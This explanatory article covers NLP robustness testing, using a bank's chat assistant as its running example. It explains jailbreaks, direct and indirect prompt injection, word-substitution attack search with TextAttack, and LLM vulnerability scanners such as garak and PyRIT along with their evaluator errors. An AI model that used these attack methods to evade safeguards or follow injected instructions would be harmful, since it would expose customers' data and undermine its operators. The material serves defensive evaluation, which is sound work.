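# From research benchmark to enterprise deployment: how NLP robustness tools are adapted, maintained and re-tested

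## What robustness tools measure

In natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language, robustness is how far a system keeps behaving correctly when its input changes, whether by accident or through an attack. Some free, open-source tools test for robustness before a system goes live, and others stop hostile text while the system is running. Researchers built most of them and scored them on benchmarks, which are standard tests with a known right answer for each item. Companies use the same tools in live applications, where the incoming text, the consequences of a mistake and the attackers may all be different, so a tool that scored well in research may not work as well there.

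A bank might put a customer-service assistant on its website. The assistant runs on a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to write replies to the text it receives. The bank's engineers give it a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before every customer's message. They also connect it to tools, functions that let it look up account records and read emails on a customer's file, including those that merchants send about disputed payments. The assistant therefore handles private data and reads text from strangers.

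### Accident and attack

*Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021) gives a formal definition of robustness that covers most uses of the word. A model f learns from pairs of a text x and its correct answer y, drawn from a distribution D. The tester then tests the model on new pairs (x′, y′) from a different distribution D′. Robust accuracy is the share of new pairs that the model gets right, meaning that f(x′) = y′.

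D′ can arise naturally or through a deliberate attack. It arises naturally when people make typos, write in dialect, or paste in a bank statement whose columns have collapsed into one long line. Such a difference between the text a tool was built on and the text it processes in use is called a distribution shift. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack as an attempt to make a neural network fail by distorting its input too subtly for people to notice. An attacker can alter a text's characters, words or whole sentences. These changes are harder to hide than changes to an image because a reader can see every altered word, so attackers usually try to keep the meaning the same instead.

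A system that withstands deliberate attacks may still handle natural variation in its input badly. Wang and colleagues cite work on image models in which robustness to artificial changes gave little or no protection against natural ones, and they say this question is relatively underexplored for text. A bank that has tested its assistant by swapping synonyms probably can't infer much about how it will handle customers who write in dialect.

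The formal definition also suits classifiers, which sort text into fixed classes such as "complaint" and "query", better than assistants, which write paragraphs that have no single correct version to compare them with. As Wang and colleagues point out, testing an assistant requires a reliable way to judge one open-ended text against another. That judgement is another source of error.

### What the attacker wants and can do

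A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can change, and what resources they have. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) also sort attacks on AI systems by goals, capabilities and knowledge, among other criteria, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). For the bank, a threat model might describe a fraudster who wants to learn another customer's balance and has one weekend to do it. The fraudster knows which company's model the bank uses but has never seen the system prompt, and can send emails to the bank but cannot log in.

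Writing down what an attacker can see and do shows which test results are relevant. Researchers separate white-box attacks, where the attacker can inspect the model's parameters, from black-box attacks, where the attacker can only send inputs and look at outputs. The fraudster has less access than either kind of attacker, because the assistant's replies go to someone else. A test that allows thousands of tries with instant feedback would overstate what the fraudster can do, though it might be about right for a logged-in customer running a script.

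Three terms for attacks on language models need separate definitions:

- A jailbreak is a user's prompt that gets a model to produce what its developer or operator forbids. If the bank has forbidden share tips, and a customer obtains one by asking the assistant to play a stockbroker in a story, the customer has jailbroken it.
- Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instruction. It is direct when the user types it, as when a customer gets the assistant to drop the bank's house style and answer in rhyme.
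- Indirect prompt injection arrives in a document, a web page or a tool's output. A merchant could put a line in an email about a disputed payment that causes the assistant to praise the merchant's shop in its summary.

Prompt injection is possible because the application combines trusted instructions and untrusted text in one prompt. Vassilev and colleagues note that in indirect injection, a third party mounts the attack and the user is often the victim. The customer who asked for a summary did nothing unusual, so screening only what customers type would miss the merchant's line.

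The meanings of "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" vary. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes lists of software risks, at first used *LLM01* to define jailbreaking as another name for direct prompt injection. Its later *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* treats jailbreaking as one form of prompt injection and allows for unintentional direct injections. A product that "detects prompt injection" may therefore have been trained mostly on jailbreaks, and the bank would need to check the product's training data to find out.

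Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that practitioners ranked prompt injection first in OWASP's list for the third year in a row, although relatively few recorded incidents involve it. The ranking is good evidence of what worries practitioners, but weaker evidence of how often a bank should expect an attack.

### Three kinds of tool

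The tools differ in when they run and what they return. An attack library is software that searches for altered inputs that make a text model fail. An engineer runs it before release, usually against a classifier, and gets a report of the altered texts that caused failures. TextAttack is an example. *Robustness Gym* (Goel, Rajani and colleagues, 2021) introduced a toolkit of the same name that combines such attacks with tests that involve no attacker.

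Scanners also run before release and return a report, but they test language models and the applications around them. Scanners such as the open-source garak and PyRIT send many hostile prompts and record which ones succeed. An evaluator determines whether each attack succeeded. It may search the reply for particular strings, such as the wording of a refusal, or use another model to judge the reply.

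A guardrail is a separate component that screens the model's inputs or outputs while the application runs and returns a decision on each one. A detector is a guardrail that classifies whether text contains a prompt injection. In the bank, a detector could read each customer message and email before the assistant does. Vassilev and colleagues caution that such components can themselves be attacked and may fail on the same inputs as the model they protect, so a detector does not necessarily add an independent layer of defence.

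A guardrail's errors reach customers immediately, while an error in a scanner's report wastes an engineer's time or leaves a weakness in place until someone else finds it.

### The metrics, from one table

Suppose the bank tries a detector on 1,000 messages, of which 100 are attacks and 900 are harmless. The figures are invented.

| | Detector flags it | Detector lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
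| Attack | 80 (true positives, TP) | 20 (false negatives, FN) | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 (false positives, FP) | 855 (true negatives, TN) | 900 |

This is a confusion table, and the usual metrics all come out of it:

- True-positive rate (TPR, also known as recall), the share of attacks that the detector flags: TP / (TP + FN) = 80 / 100 = 80%.
- False-positive rate (FPR), the share of harmless inputs that it flags: FP / (FP + TN) = 45 / 900 = 5%.
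- Precision, the share of flags that are correct: TP / (TP + FP) = 80 / 125 = 64%.
- F1, which combines precision and TPR: 2 × precision × TPR / (precision + TPR) = 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / 1.44 ≈ 0.71.
- Attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempted attacks that the evaluator judges to have succeeded: successes / attempts = 20 / 100 = 20%, if every attack that gets past the detector then works.

Plain accuracy is less useful here. The detector classifies 935 of 1,000 messages correctly (93.5%), but a detector that never flagged anything would score 90%.

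The attack success rate (ASR) depends on whether it is measured for the detector alone or for the whole application. If 20 of 100 attacks get past the detector, its ASR is 20%. If the language model behind it then refuses 12 of those 20, only 8 succeed, and the ASR of the whole assistant is 8%. The rate also depends on whether it counts attempts or goals. If the 100 attacks were 20 different goals with five wordings each, and the 8 successes fell on 8 different goals, the attacker succeeded in 8% of attempts but achieved 40% of the goals. The goal-based figure may be less misleading when an attacker can simply try again.

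Most detectors score each text, and the company chooses the threshold, called the operating point, above which a score counts as a flag. Lowering the threshold flags more attacks but also more harmless messages, so TPR and FPR rise together. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR against FPR across all thresholds. If a vendor quotes a TPR without the FPR at the same threshold, the company can't tell what share of harmless messages the detector would flag.

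TPR is measured only on attacks and FPR only on harmless text, so a change in the proportion of attacks does not by itself alter either rate. Precision and F1 do depend on that proportion. In the table, one message in ten is an attack. If attacks were rarer, the same detector at the same threshold would have lower precision, because it would wrongly flag more harmless messages for each attack it caught.

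### From a benchmark score to a decision

A benchmark consists of a fixed set of inputs, a rule for labelling them and a metric. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes the task and metric together as a stand-in for a phenomenon that cannot be measured directly. In its example, GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. Construct validity is how well the stand-in represents the phenomenon. For a detector, the phenomenon might be recognising prompt injection, and the stand-in a few thousand collected texts.

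Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The review was not specific to security benchmarks, so their shares could be higher or lower. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) finds that researchers mostly report a benchmark result as though it were the capability itself.

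A bank that installs a tool because the tool's documentation says it "catches 80% of prompt injections" is assuming that the bank's own inputs resemble the benchmark's, that the benchmark's labels are right, and that future attacks will resemble past ones.

Whether the inputs are similar depends partly on sampling. A benchmark's items are a sample from a much larger set of possible items, and 27% of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues relied at least partly on convenience sampling, which uses whatever data is easy to get. Their example is questions from an exam that bans calculators. The examiners picked numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score on those questions would not predict how it does with larger numbers. Similarly, a benchmark of short chat messages may predict little about performance on long emails with signatures, disclaimers and quoted replies.

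The measured TPR also depends on chance. If a tool catches 80 of 100 attacks, a standard 95% interval for its TPR runs from roughly 71% to 87%, and even that range assumes the attacks are a random sample of the ones the bank will face. Only 16% of the reviewed benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Labels can be wrong without anyone noticing. Many attack methods for text assume that a small edit leaves the correct answer unchanged. Wang and colleagues cite a study of several such methods in which, for a significant portion of the edited texts, the original label no longer fit or human raters disagreed strongly about the label. A model marked wrong on such a text may have classified it correctly. Detectors also have borderline cases. A customer who writes "ignore my last message, I found the card" is giving an instruction to disregard earlier text,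 and a careless labelling rule could count it as an attack.

The assumption about future attacks is the hardest to check, because the evidence does not exist yet. According to Vassilev and colleagues, a defence's value depends on how well it withstands unforeseen attacks as well as existing ones, and new defences often look very strong until someone tries a type of attack that their designers had not considered. They propose that researchers try to break their own defences, which is slow and difficult. NAAIMES (2026), an international best-practice document on automated evaluation, excludes adversarial probing of safeguards from its scope. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective, but adds that they may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources.

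### What production adds

Production, meaning live use by real customers, brings demands that a benchmark score leaves out, including high message volume and the need for quick replies. A false positive rate of 5% looks small on 1,000 test messages, but on 20,000 harmless messages a day it would block 1,000 ordinary requests. If a detector takes a fifth of a second to check each text and the assistant reads five emails one after another, the customer waits an extra second before the assistant starts writing.

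The bank also has its own rules. It wants its assistant to refuse requests for share tips, which a public benchmark would probably count as harmless. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft method for designing assessments, is based on the observation that requirements differ considerably between applications, so each organisation builds tests around its own objectives.

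The bank's engineers may rewrite the system prompt one week and move to a newer model the next, and either change can affect which attacks work. Customers' language also shifts. Goel and colleagues mention a model that picks out names in news articles and goes out of date as new names appear. They argue that a company has to keep re-evaluating a model to know whether it should still be in use.

Accountability is the demand that metrics capture least. If the assistant reveals a balance to the wrong person, or turns away a customer who has just lost a card, the customer will complain to the bank, regardless of who wrote the detector. Someone at the bank has to be able to say who chose the detector's threshold, on what evidence, and when anyone last checked it.

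## Attack libraries for text classifiers, and the attacks companies report

Attack libraries date from the period before companies put chat assistants on their websites, when many used simpler language systems, including classifiers. The bank from the earlier example might have used a classifier to sort incoming messages into complaints, which staff have to answer by a deadline, and queries, which can wait. Someone who wanted a complaint to go unnoticed, or a scam message to pass as routine, would have had a reason to fool it.

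### How TextAttack looks for a failure

By 2020 researchers had published a good number of attacks on text models, but each attack came with its own code, and the tests often used different data and different models. Nobody could compare them fairly. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, rebuilt 16 of them in a single free Python framework. They treat an attack as a search through all the possible rewordings of a text for one that makes the model fail and still counts as a fair test. Each attack in the library has four parts:

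- The goal function determines whether the attack has succeeded. For the bank's classifier, success could mean any wrong label or one particular wrong label, such as "query". For a translation model, it could mean a translation that shares no words with the original one.
- The transformation produces candidate changes. It may swap a word for a near-synonym, replace a letter with a lookalike, or delete and transpose letters.
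- The constraints discard candidates that change the text too much. They may cap the number of altered words or require a noun to replace a noun. Some compare sentence encodings, which are lists of numbers that represent a sentence's meaning, and reject a candidate whose numbers have moved too far.
- The search method picks which candidates to try, and in what order. A greedy search keeps the best change at each step, while a genetic algorithm keeps a pool of altered texts and combines the promising ones.

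The parts are interchangeable. TextFooler, one of the 16 attacks, swaps words for near-synonyms to fool classifiers, and a researcher only has to write a new goal function to use it against a translation model. A companion paper, also called *TextAttack* (2020), presents the framework as a tool for developers as well as researchers. The framework works with any model that takes in text and returns output the goal function can process. For a classifier, that output is a list of scores, one per label.

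Developers can also use the attacks to retrain a model, which is called adversarial training. The software attacks the training texts, replaces the originals with the altered versions and continues training the model. Morris and colleagues tried this on a small neural network they had trained on 3,000 texts from a sentiment dataset. The table gives its accuracy, in per cent, on ordinary texts and under three attacks. DeepWordBug alters characters, and HotFlip uses the model's internals to pick words to swap.

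| Training | No attack | DeepWordBug | TextFooler | HotFlip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.3 | 23.5 | 2.2 | 64.6 |
| Against DeepWordBug (75 rounds) | 73.2 | 44.7 | 13.4 | 66.9 |
| Against TextFooler (20 rounds) | 61.9 | 40.1 | 29.6 | 55.8 |

TextFooler reduced the accuracy of a model with ordinary training from 77.3% to 2.2%, an attack success rate (ASR) of about 97% on the texts the model had classified correctly. Training against TextFooler raised accuracy under attack to 29.6% but lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by 15 points. If the bank's classifier lost that much, it would misfile 15 more of every 100 ordinary messages and gain partial protection against an attack that may never happen. A larger model with more training data might lose less.

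### What a search costs

Suppose the bank's engineer attacks a 20-word sentence. A common search method first ranks the words by importance. It can use 20 queries to do this, removing each word in turn, sending the shortened sentence to the classifier and recording how far the score for the correct label drops. If the correct label is "complaint" and its score falls from 0.91 to 0.55 without one word, but only to 0.90 without another, the search starts with the word that caused the larger drop.

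It then tries replacements. Testing 50 substitutes for each of five words adds 5 × 50 = 250 queries, so a single sentence takes at most 20 + 250 = 270. These numbers are illustrative, and the actual count can be lower because the search stops once the label changes and the constraints remove some substitutes before they reach the classifier.

A thousand sentences require up to 270,000 queries, which would take 7.5 hours at 10 queries a second. TextAttack saves some of this time by storing earlier results. Morris and colleagues report that this alone made one genetic algorithm five times faster.

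An engineer with a copy of the classifier can do this overnight, but an outsider would have to send the bank up to 270 slightly different versions of the same message.

### Assumptions that may not hold in a company

The bank can limit how many messages a customer sends, and 270 near-copies of one complaint from one account should be easy to spot if the bank checks for them. An attacker could spread them over many accounts, but that takes time or money.

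The outsider also can't see the classifier's scores. A customer who writes to the bank may not even learn the message's label, only whether someone answers by the deadline. Removing one word usually doesn't change the label, so an attacker who sees only labels learns little about which words matter.

TextAttack tests one model with a fixed set of labels. In the bank, a message may pass through a spam filter before it reaches the classifier, and a supervisor may review the queries afterwards. An altered message has to get past all of them. The labels also change. If the bank adds a category for suspected fraud, some of last year's test messages will have a new correct label.

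All of this suggests that an outsider would succeed less often than the library does. But the library's ASR isn't a strict upper limit, because an outsider isn't limited to swapping words and could, for example, rewrite the whole message.

The remaining assumption is that the substitution preserves the meaning.

### How many of the successes were real

Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) checked that assumption in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, a wider study of more than 20 models. They ran five well-known attacks, including TextFooler and DeepWordBug, against 19 models on two tasks. One task, MNLI, is to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The other, AG News, is to sort news stories by topic.

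The usual attack success rate (ASR) is calculated only on texts that the model classified correctly before they were altered. If x is such a text with correct label y, and x′ is the altered version, the attack succeeds when the model's prediction f(x′) differs from y. Gupta and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if y was also still the correct label of x′ and a detector they had trained to tell altered texts from real ones did not flag x′.

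Under the newer measure, TextFooler's success rate on MNLI against the model GPT2-XL fell from 94.9% to 6%. DeepWordBug's rate fell the least of the five attacks on that task, but it still compromised 51.5% fewer of the examples than the older measure had indicated.

Part of the fall came from attacks that changed the correct answer. On MNLI, three of the five attacks did this about 40% of the time, and a fourth, BAE, did it more often. The share was lower on AG News, between 11% and 32%, probably because a story about football is still about football when a few words are replaced with synonyms, whereas changing one word can change the answer on MNLI.

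The detector accounts for much of the rest. If 40% of TextFooler's successes against GPT2-XL had changed the correct label, about 57% of the texts would still have counted as successful attacks before the detector was applied. On that rough estimate, the detector lowered the success rate from 57% to 6%. Gupta and colleagues had trained it on TextFooler's output, which gave it an advantage. On MNLI, it also caught between 40% and 84% of the valid examples from attacks it had not been trained on, except BAE. But none of the attacks was designed to evade it, so an attacker who knew about the detector might do better.

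The 6% is approximate for other reasons too. It comes from a sample of 100 texts per task, and GPT-4, a large language model, judged whether the correct label had changed, with an estimated error of 10–20%. The detector also flagged 6.6% of unaltered MNLI texts. Gupta and colleagues consider that rate functional, but a bank that processes many texts might not.

Even with those reservations, the study is good evidence that the older success rates were too high. If the bank's engineer reported an ASR of 95%, a manager might reasonably spend money on a defence. Before reporting it, the engineer should read a sample of the altered messages and discard those whose meaning has changed. AdversNLP, a framework that builds on TextAttack, adds a guide for people who audit an application. An auditor would want to know the corrected ASR, how many queries the attack used and whether it needed the scores.

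Simple tests sometimes revealed more than the attacks. Gupta and colleagues also used CheckList, which tests whether a model has the basic skills its task needs, such as handling negation or telling two names apart. All 19 models scored above 89% on a standard test of whether two questions mean the same thing, but accuracy on the CheckList tests for that task fell as low as 51%. Larger models generally did better, but the improvement levelled off.

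### Robustness Gym, and failures without an attacker

Goel and colleagues sort the tests in their toolkit, Robustness Gym, into four kinds:

- A subpopulation is a subset of existing data on which the model might do badly, such as film reviews of fewer than 50 words.
- A transformation changes every text in some set way, for example by adding typing errors, to see whether the model still responds correctly.
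- An attack changes texts in order to exploit a weakness. Robustness Gym can run TextAttack's attacks for this.
- An evaluation set is data from elsewhere, or data that someone has written for the purpose.

These tests need very different amounts of computing power. A team can test a subpopulation using predictions the model has already made, so Goel and colleagues recommend this to teams with little computing power and advise them to avoid attacks. They also suggest that a team keep its old tests and rerun them after each change to the model, as software engineers do.

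The researchers tried the toolkit in a three-hour video call with a member of the team behind a commercial sentiment classifier at Salesforce, the business-software company. One researcher ran everything on a laptop. The team supplied its evaluation data and let the researcher send texts to the model.

The team mainly cared about bias, so the session started with texts that mentioned any of nine identity-related words. The model did no worse on these texts than on average, but it did up to 18% worse on some topics. Typing errors and paraphrases lowered performance by 6%, and performance was 5% lower on a public sentiment dataset. Performance dropped significantly on 12 of 172 subpopulations and under all four transformations.

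Nobody ran an adversarial attack in the session. The largest drop came from ordinary texts about particular subjects, which the team already had in its data. For a company with an afternoon for testing, splitting its existing data by topic is probably a better first step than a word-substitution attack.

The case study is weak evidence for the toolkit. Several of the toolkit's designers worked at Salesforce, and the enthusiastic feedback came from one person. Anyone who checks 172 subsets will also find a few bad ones by chance, particularly if the subsets are small, so the team would have needed to confirm the 12 on new data. In VentureBeat's *Salesforce researchers release framework to test NLP model robustness*, Nazneen Rajani, who led the work at Salesforce, hoped that robustness testing would become a standard part of building NLP systems. It was far from standard in September 2020,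 when Goel and colleagues found that only 6% of 3,301 models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, had documentation with any evaluation results.

Goel and colleagues also used the toolkit to test entity linking, the task of matching a name in a text to the right Wikipedia entry. For example, in a sentence about driving a Lincoln to Lincoln, the first Lincoln is a car and the second is a city. They compared services from Google, Microsoft and Amazon with three academic systems and a simple rule that always picks the most popular entry with a matching name.

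On 100,000 names from Wikipedia, an academic system called Bootleg matched 12 percentage points more of them to the correct entry than Microsoft's, the best commercial service. All the systems did worse on rare entities. On a second dataset, AIDA, a simple rule beat all three commercial services by at least 1.7 points. Google's score on AIDA was 54.1% when every name in a sentence was capitalized and 38.2% when none was, and Microsoft's fell from 66.0% to 35.7%. Customers who type on their phones often leave out capitals, and a company that had chosen either service by its overall score would not have known about this drop.

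The comparison was not entirely even. Amazon's service finds names but doesn't link them, so the researchers added a basic matching step. The categories of rare and common entities came from Bootleg's designers, and Goel and colleagues acknowledge that this may have helped Bootleg look consistent.

### What came after

TextAttack and Robustness Gym date from a time when a language system usually had one task, and a tester could compare its output with a known right answer. An attacker facing a chat assistant usually writes a request or an instruction and reads the reply, rather than starting from a correctly classified text and looking for synonyms. Companies now test these assistants with scanners and protect them with guardrails.

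The older methods still apply to classifiers, including those used as guardrails. TextAttack searches for failures like a reworded prompt that gets past a detector. Gupta and colleagues argued in 2023 that many applications don't need a general-purpose model and that a mid-sized model trained for one task still did better on that task. A bank that only wants to sort its messages may well have kept its classifier.

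### What practitioners say they have seen

Early researchers wrote little about whether anyone was attacking these systems. For *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations, though in smaller ones the two were sometimes the same person. They asked which attack on a machine-learning system would hurt the organisation most. Ten organisations chose poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the data a model learns from. Only two chose adversarial examples, the altered inputs that attack libraries produce. Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the tools to secure their machine-learning systems. One analyst said that phishing and malware were the main worry and that attacks on models looked "futuristic".

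These were mostly large or security-conscious organisations in the United States and Europe, and none were start-ups. They were asked which attack they feared most, so their answers don't show how often any attack happened.

In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners, and 24 of them (17.3%) said that someone or something had circumvented their AI systems. When asked to describe what happened, six of the 24 reported data breaches, four reported conventional security problems such as stolen computing power, and nine left the answer blank or wrote something too vague to classify. The other five, 3.6% of the sample, described attacks on machine learning.

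Three of the five cases were evasion, which means altering an input so that a model gets it wrong. One involved job applicants who used spam to improve their chances. The other two evasion cases concerned image recognition in self-driving vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. The remaining two cases were poisoning. In one, workers who had to label training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work.

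The researchers recruited the 139 practitioners through personal networks and online communities, not by random sampling. If the sample had been random, a 95% interval for the 3.6% would run from about 1.5% to 8%. The 3.6% is also a share of people, not of systems or years, so the bank couldn't use it to estimate how many attacks to expect next year.

A year later, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 practitioners what an outsider could do to their systems. Only 4.1% described a system that gave outsiders enough access for a white-box evasion attack, while 34.6% described one that gave them enough for a black-box attack.

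They also compared the number of queries outsiders could send with the number that published black-box attacks need, which they took from an earlier survey of 11 papers.

| Queries | Papers whose attack needs this many | Practitioners who allow this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 36.5% |
| Under 100 | 2 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 7.4% |
| Over 100,000 | 0 | 1.1% |
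| No limit | – | 15.6% |
| No answer | – | 19.1% |

Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers have been too generous in what they assume attackers can do. Most of the papers use a number of queries in a range that fewer than 5% of practitioners reported, and the 270-query search on a single sentence would fall in the same range. But an attacker who needs 270 queries can also attack any system that allows more. The rows for 1,000 queries and above add up to 24% of the sample, so the limit on queries would rule out the search at many companies but leave about a quarter exposed to it.

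The 271 practitioners worked with all kinds of data, so the proportions for text alone could differ. They also described only the access they knew about, and Grosse and colleagues note that the real exposure may be higher.

Apruzzese and colleagues had already made the complaint about academic attackers in the title of their paper, *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*. A gradient shows how each small change to an input would move the model's score, and computing it directly requires access to the model's parameters. Grosse and colleagues cite the paper for the points that attackers weigh costs against benefits and that attacks in practice have not needed to be as complex as those in journals. For example, a fraudster who can persuade a bank employee to move a complaint does not need to run a genetic algorithm.

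The most recent and smallest study of practitioners is *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 12 professionals and 15 students. Five of the 12 professionals had come across security vulnerabilities in machine-learning projects. A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit, so these five had not necessarily seen an attack. People with a background in security were more likely to worry about attacks on machine learning, while a background in machine learning made no clear difference.

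The students tried two hacking exercises, one of which involved poisoning a chatbot's training data, and afterwards more of them saw a connection between machine learning and security. Only one of the 15 had previously learned about adversarial machine learning from such exercises, while nine had learned about attacks on websites that way. The researchers found some of the professionals at a conference in 2023, so the survey may be a poor guide to current views in the industry.

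### Whether few reports mean low risk

A manager at the bank would be partly right to conclude from these surveys that attacks on classifiers are rare and that the bank can ignore them. Many systems gave outsiders no way to send queries, which explains the absence of attacks on those systems. Respondents in the 2022 survey often dismissed a threat because nobody outside could reach the data. Attackers also had easier options, such as phishing.

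Few reported attacks are weak evidence that few attacks happen. Before an attack shows up in a survey, someone has to notice that the system made a mistake, recognise that a person caused it and be willing to say so. Suppose, for illustration, that 40 people a year get a message past the bank's classifier by rewording it. If staff notice one in ten of these misfiled messages and put three of those four down to ordinary error, the bank could honestly report one attack, or none if the employee who fills in the survey never heard about it.

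The interviews give some reason to think that companies were missing attacks. Kumar and colleagues found that most security engineers couldn't detect or respond to attacks on machine-learning systems. In the 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues, respondents often struggled to tell attacks from ordinary failures. One respondent described users who posted trial comments to find out what triggered the company's abuse and spam filters, then shared what they had learned. This was a black-box evasion attempt that needed no software. The respondent described it in an answer about a different threat, membership inference, in which an attacker tries to work out whether a particular record was in the training data. A count of the replies to the question about incidents would therefore have missed it.

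None of this shows how large the undercount is, so the true number of attacks could be close to the reported one or many times higher. In the 2023 survey, researchers asked how likely practitioners were to notice an attack, but they couldn't use the answers because these clustered around the middle of the 100-point scale.

The spread of chat assistants makes the old counts an even poorer guide. In the 2023 survey, 48.1% of the practitioners said that outsiders couldn't query their model, and 37% that outsiders couldn't see its outputs. A public chat assistant has to let anyone type a message and read the full reply, and they can then try again in different words, as the spam-filter users did. The survey left out people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so its figures don't cover this situation.

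Attackers may also have more to gain. Fooling the bank's old classifier could delay a complaint, while fooling an assistant with access to account records might reveal a customer's balance. If attackers do weigh effort against gain, they have more reason to try now than in 2022, so a low rate of attacks then is weak evidence for a low rate today. The small number of recorded prompt-injection incidents that Infosecurity Magazine reported in 2026 may also be an undercount, for the same reasons.

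The surveys are more useful for deciding what to test first. Based on them, the bank has a fair amount of reason to start with an attacker who sends ordinary messages and watches what happens, and little reason to start with one who knows the model's parameters. To learn how often such attacks occur, the bank would have to check its own records. Staff could read a random sample of messages the classifier marked as routine, and search the logs for runs of near-identical messages that stop soon after one gets a different label.

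## Vulnerability scanners for language models, and how often they misjudge a result

Scanners test chat assistants in roughly the way attack libraries test classifiers. In *Red team your AI model with garak*, a tutorial on Red Hat's developer site, Aracan (2026) describes a team that has just released an internal chatbot when its security colleagues ask whether anyone has tried to jailbreak it. Aracan suggests running a first scan with garak on hardware the team already owns.

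A scan like this produces an attack success rate (ASR). The rate's reliability depends mostly on the evaluator, the part of the scanner that classifies each attack as a success or failure.

### One scan, step by step

Suppose the bank wants to know whether customers can get share tips out of its assistant. An engineer connects the scanner to the assistant, which becomes the target. The scanner's attacker component sends a prompt, perhaps one asking the assistant to play a stockbroker, and the scanner stores the reply. The evaluator reads the reply, sometimes with the prompt, and returns 1 if the attack succeeded or 0 if it failed. After a few thousand rounds, the scanner averages these scores and reports an ASR for each type of attack, usually with the prompts and replies attached.

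Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, found this architecture in all four scanners they examined. Each scanner's test suite is a collection of attacker–evaluator pairs, because different attacks need different definitions of success. An attack that asks for malware succeeds if the reply contains malicious code, while one that tries to make the model adopt a forbidden persona might succeed as soon as the persona's name appears.

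In garak, attacks are called "probes", the component that judges replies is a "detector", and the "evaluator" only handles reporting. A garak detector is what is usually called an evaluator, not a guardrail. garak runs every probe unless the user picks some, and by default it scores each probe with the detectors recommended for it. garak's *Managing it* describes another mode that runs all the chosen probes with all the chosen detectors, which can pair an attack with a detector meant for a different attack.

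### Two kinds of attacker, two kinds of evaluator

Some scanners send fixed prompts from a stored list. The prompts are inexpensive to run and the same in every scan, but whoever wrote them knew nothing about the bank. Other scanners use an attacker model, a second language model instructed to write hostile prompts. It can work from a description of the target, and in some scanners it reads each reply before writing the next prompt. This costs more, and because the prompts differ between scans, two scans may give different results even if the assistant hasn't changed.

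Evaluators also come in two kinds, and each can misjudge a harmless reply. A string-matching evaluator might count every reply as a successful attack unless it contains a refusal phrase such as "I can't help with that". If the assistant answers the stockbroker prompt with "Our branch advisers deal with investments. Shall I book you an appointment?", the evaluator records a successful attack even though the reply gives no share tip.

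A model-based evaluator would probably get that one right. It might misjudge "I can't recommend shares. Before you see an adviser, think about how long you could leave the money alone." The second sentence sounds a bit like investment advice, and an evaluator told to look for investment advice could flag it.

Brokman and colleagues collected real errors of both kinds. One string-matching evaluator counted the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, so it passed a reply stating that the model was willing to produce unethical content. Another missed a successful attack because it searched for a colon after the persona's name and the model had left the colon out. A model-based evaluator rated a reply safe even though the reply gave the forbidden information after a refusal. Its written explanation was that any refusal made the whole reply safe.

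### How the scanners differ

garak, which is associated with Nvidia, had the widest range of attacks in the comparison, with more than 20 attacker–evaluator pairs. Most of its prompts were fixed and most of its evaluators matched strings. It also connects to Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails, so an engineer can scan the same model with and without protection. Brokman and colleagues recommend it to large organisations that have many different applications and want something ready to use.

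Microsoft's PyRIT is closer to a toolkit than a ready-made scanner. Language models write the attacks and judge the replies, and the user can edit the instructions for both. In a multi-turn attack, the attacker model exchanges messages with the target, and after each reply an evaluator model judges whether the attack has succeeded and whether to continue. Evaluators can return a yes or no, a rank from 1 to 5 or a score between 0 and 1, and one model can assess another's judgements. PyRIT suits teams that can write good prompts themselves. The version tested produced no formal report.

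Giskard combines fixed prompts with prompts that a model writes for the specific application. The user describes the assistant, and for some attacks one model turns that description into a list of safety requirements, a second writes prompts meant to make the assistant violate them, and a third judges the replies. This would be useful to the bank, whose ban on share tips is unlikely to be in any public list of attacks. But generating the requirements adds another source of error. In one test, the first model produced a requirement that the assistant offer users a reporting mechanism, although the description said that it worked without outside mechanisms. The evaluator then marked an appropriate refusal to help with hacking as a failure.

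CyberSecEval, from Meta, mainly tests models that write code. It draws its tests from a database of insecure code. One test shows the model the ten lines before an insecure passage and checks whether the model completes them in the same unsafe way. Another turns the passage into a request in ordinary language. The evaluator looks for patterns that Meta's security experts have identified as unsafe. The bank's assistant writes no code, so most of this would be irrelevant to it.

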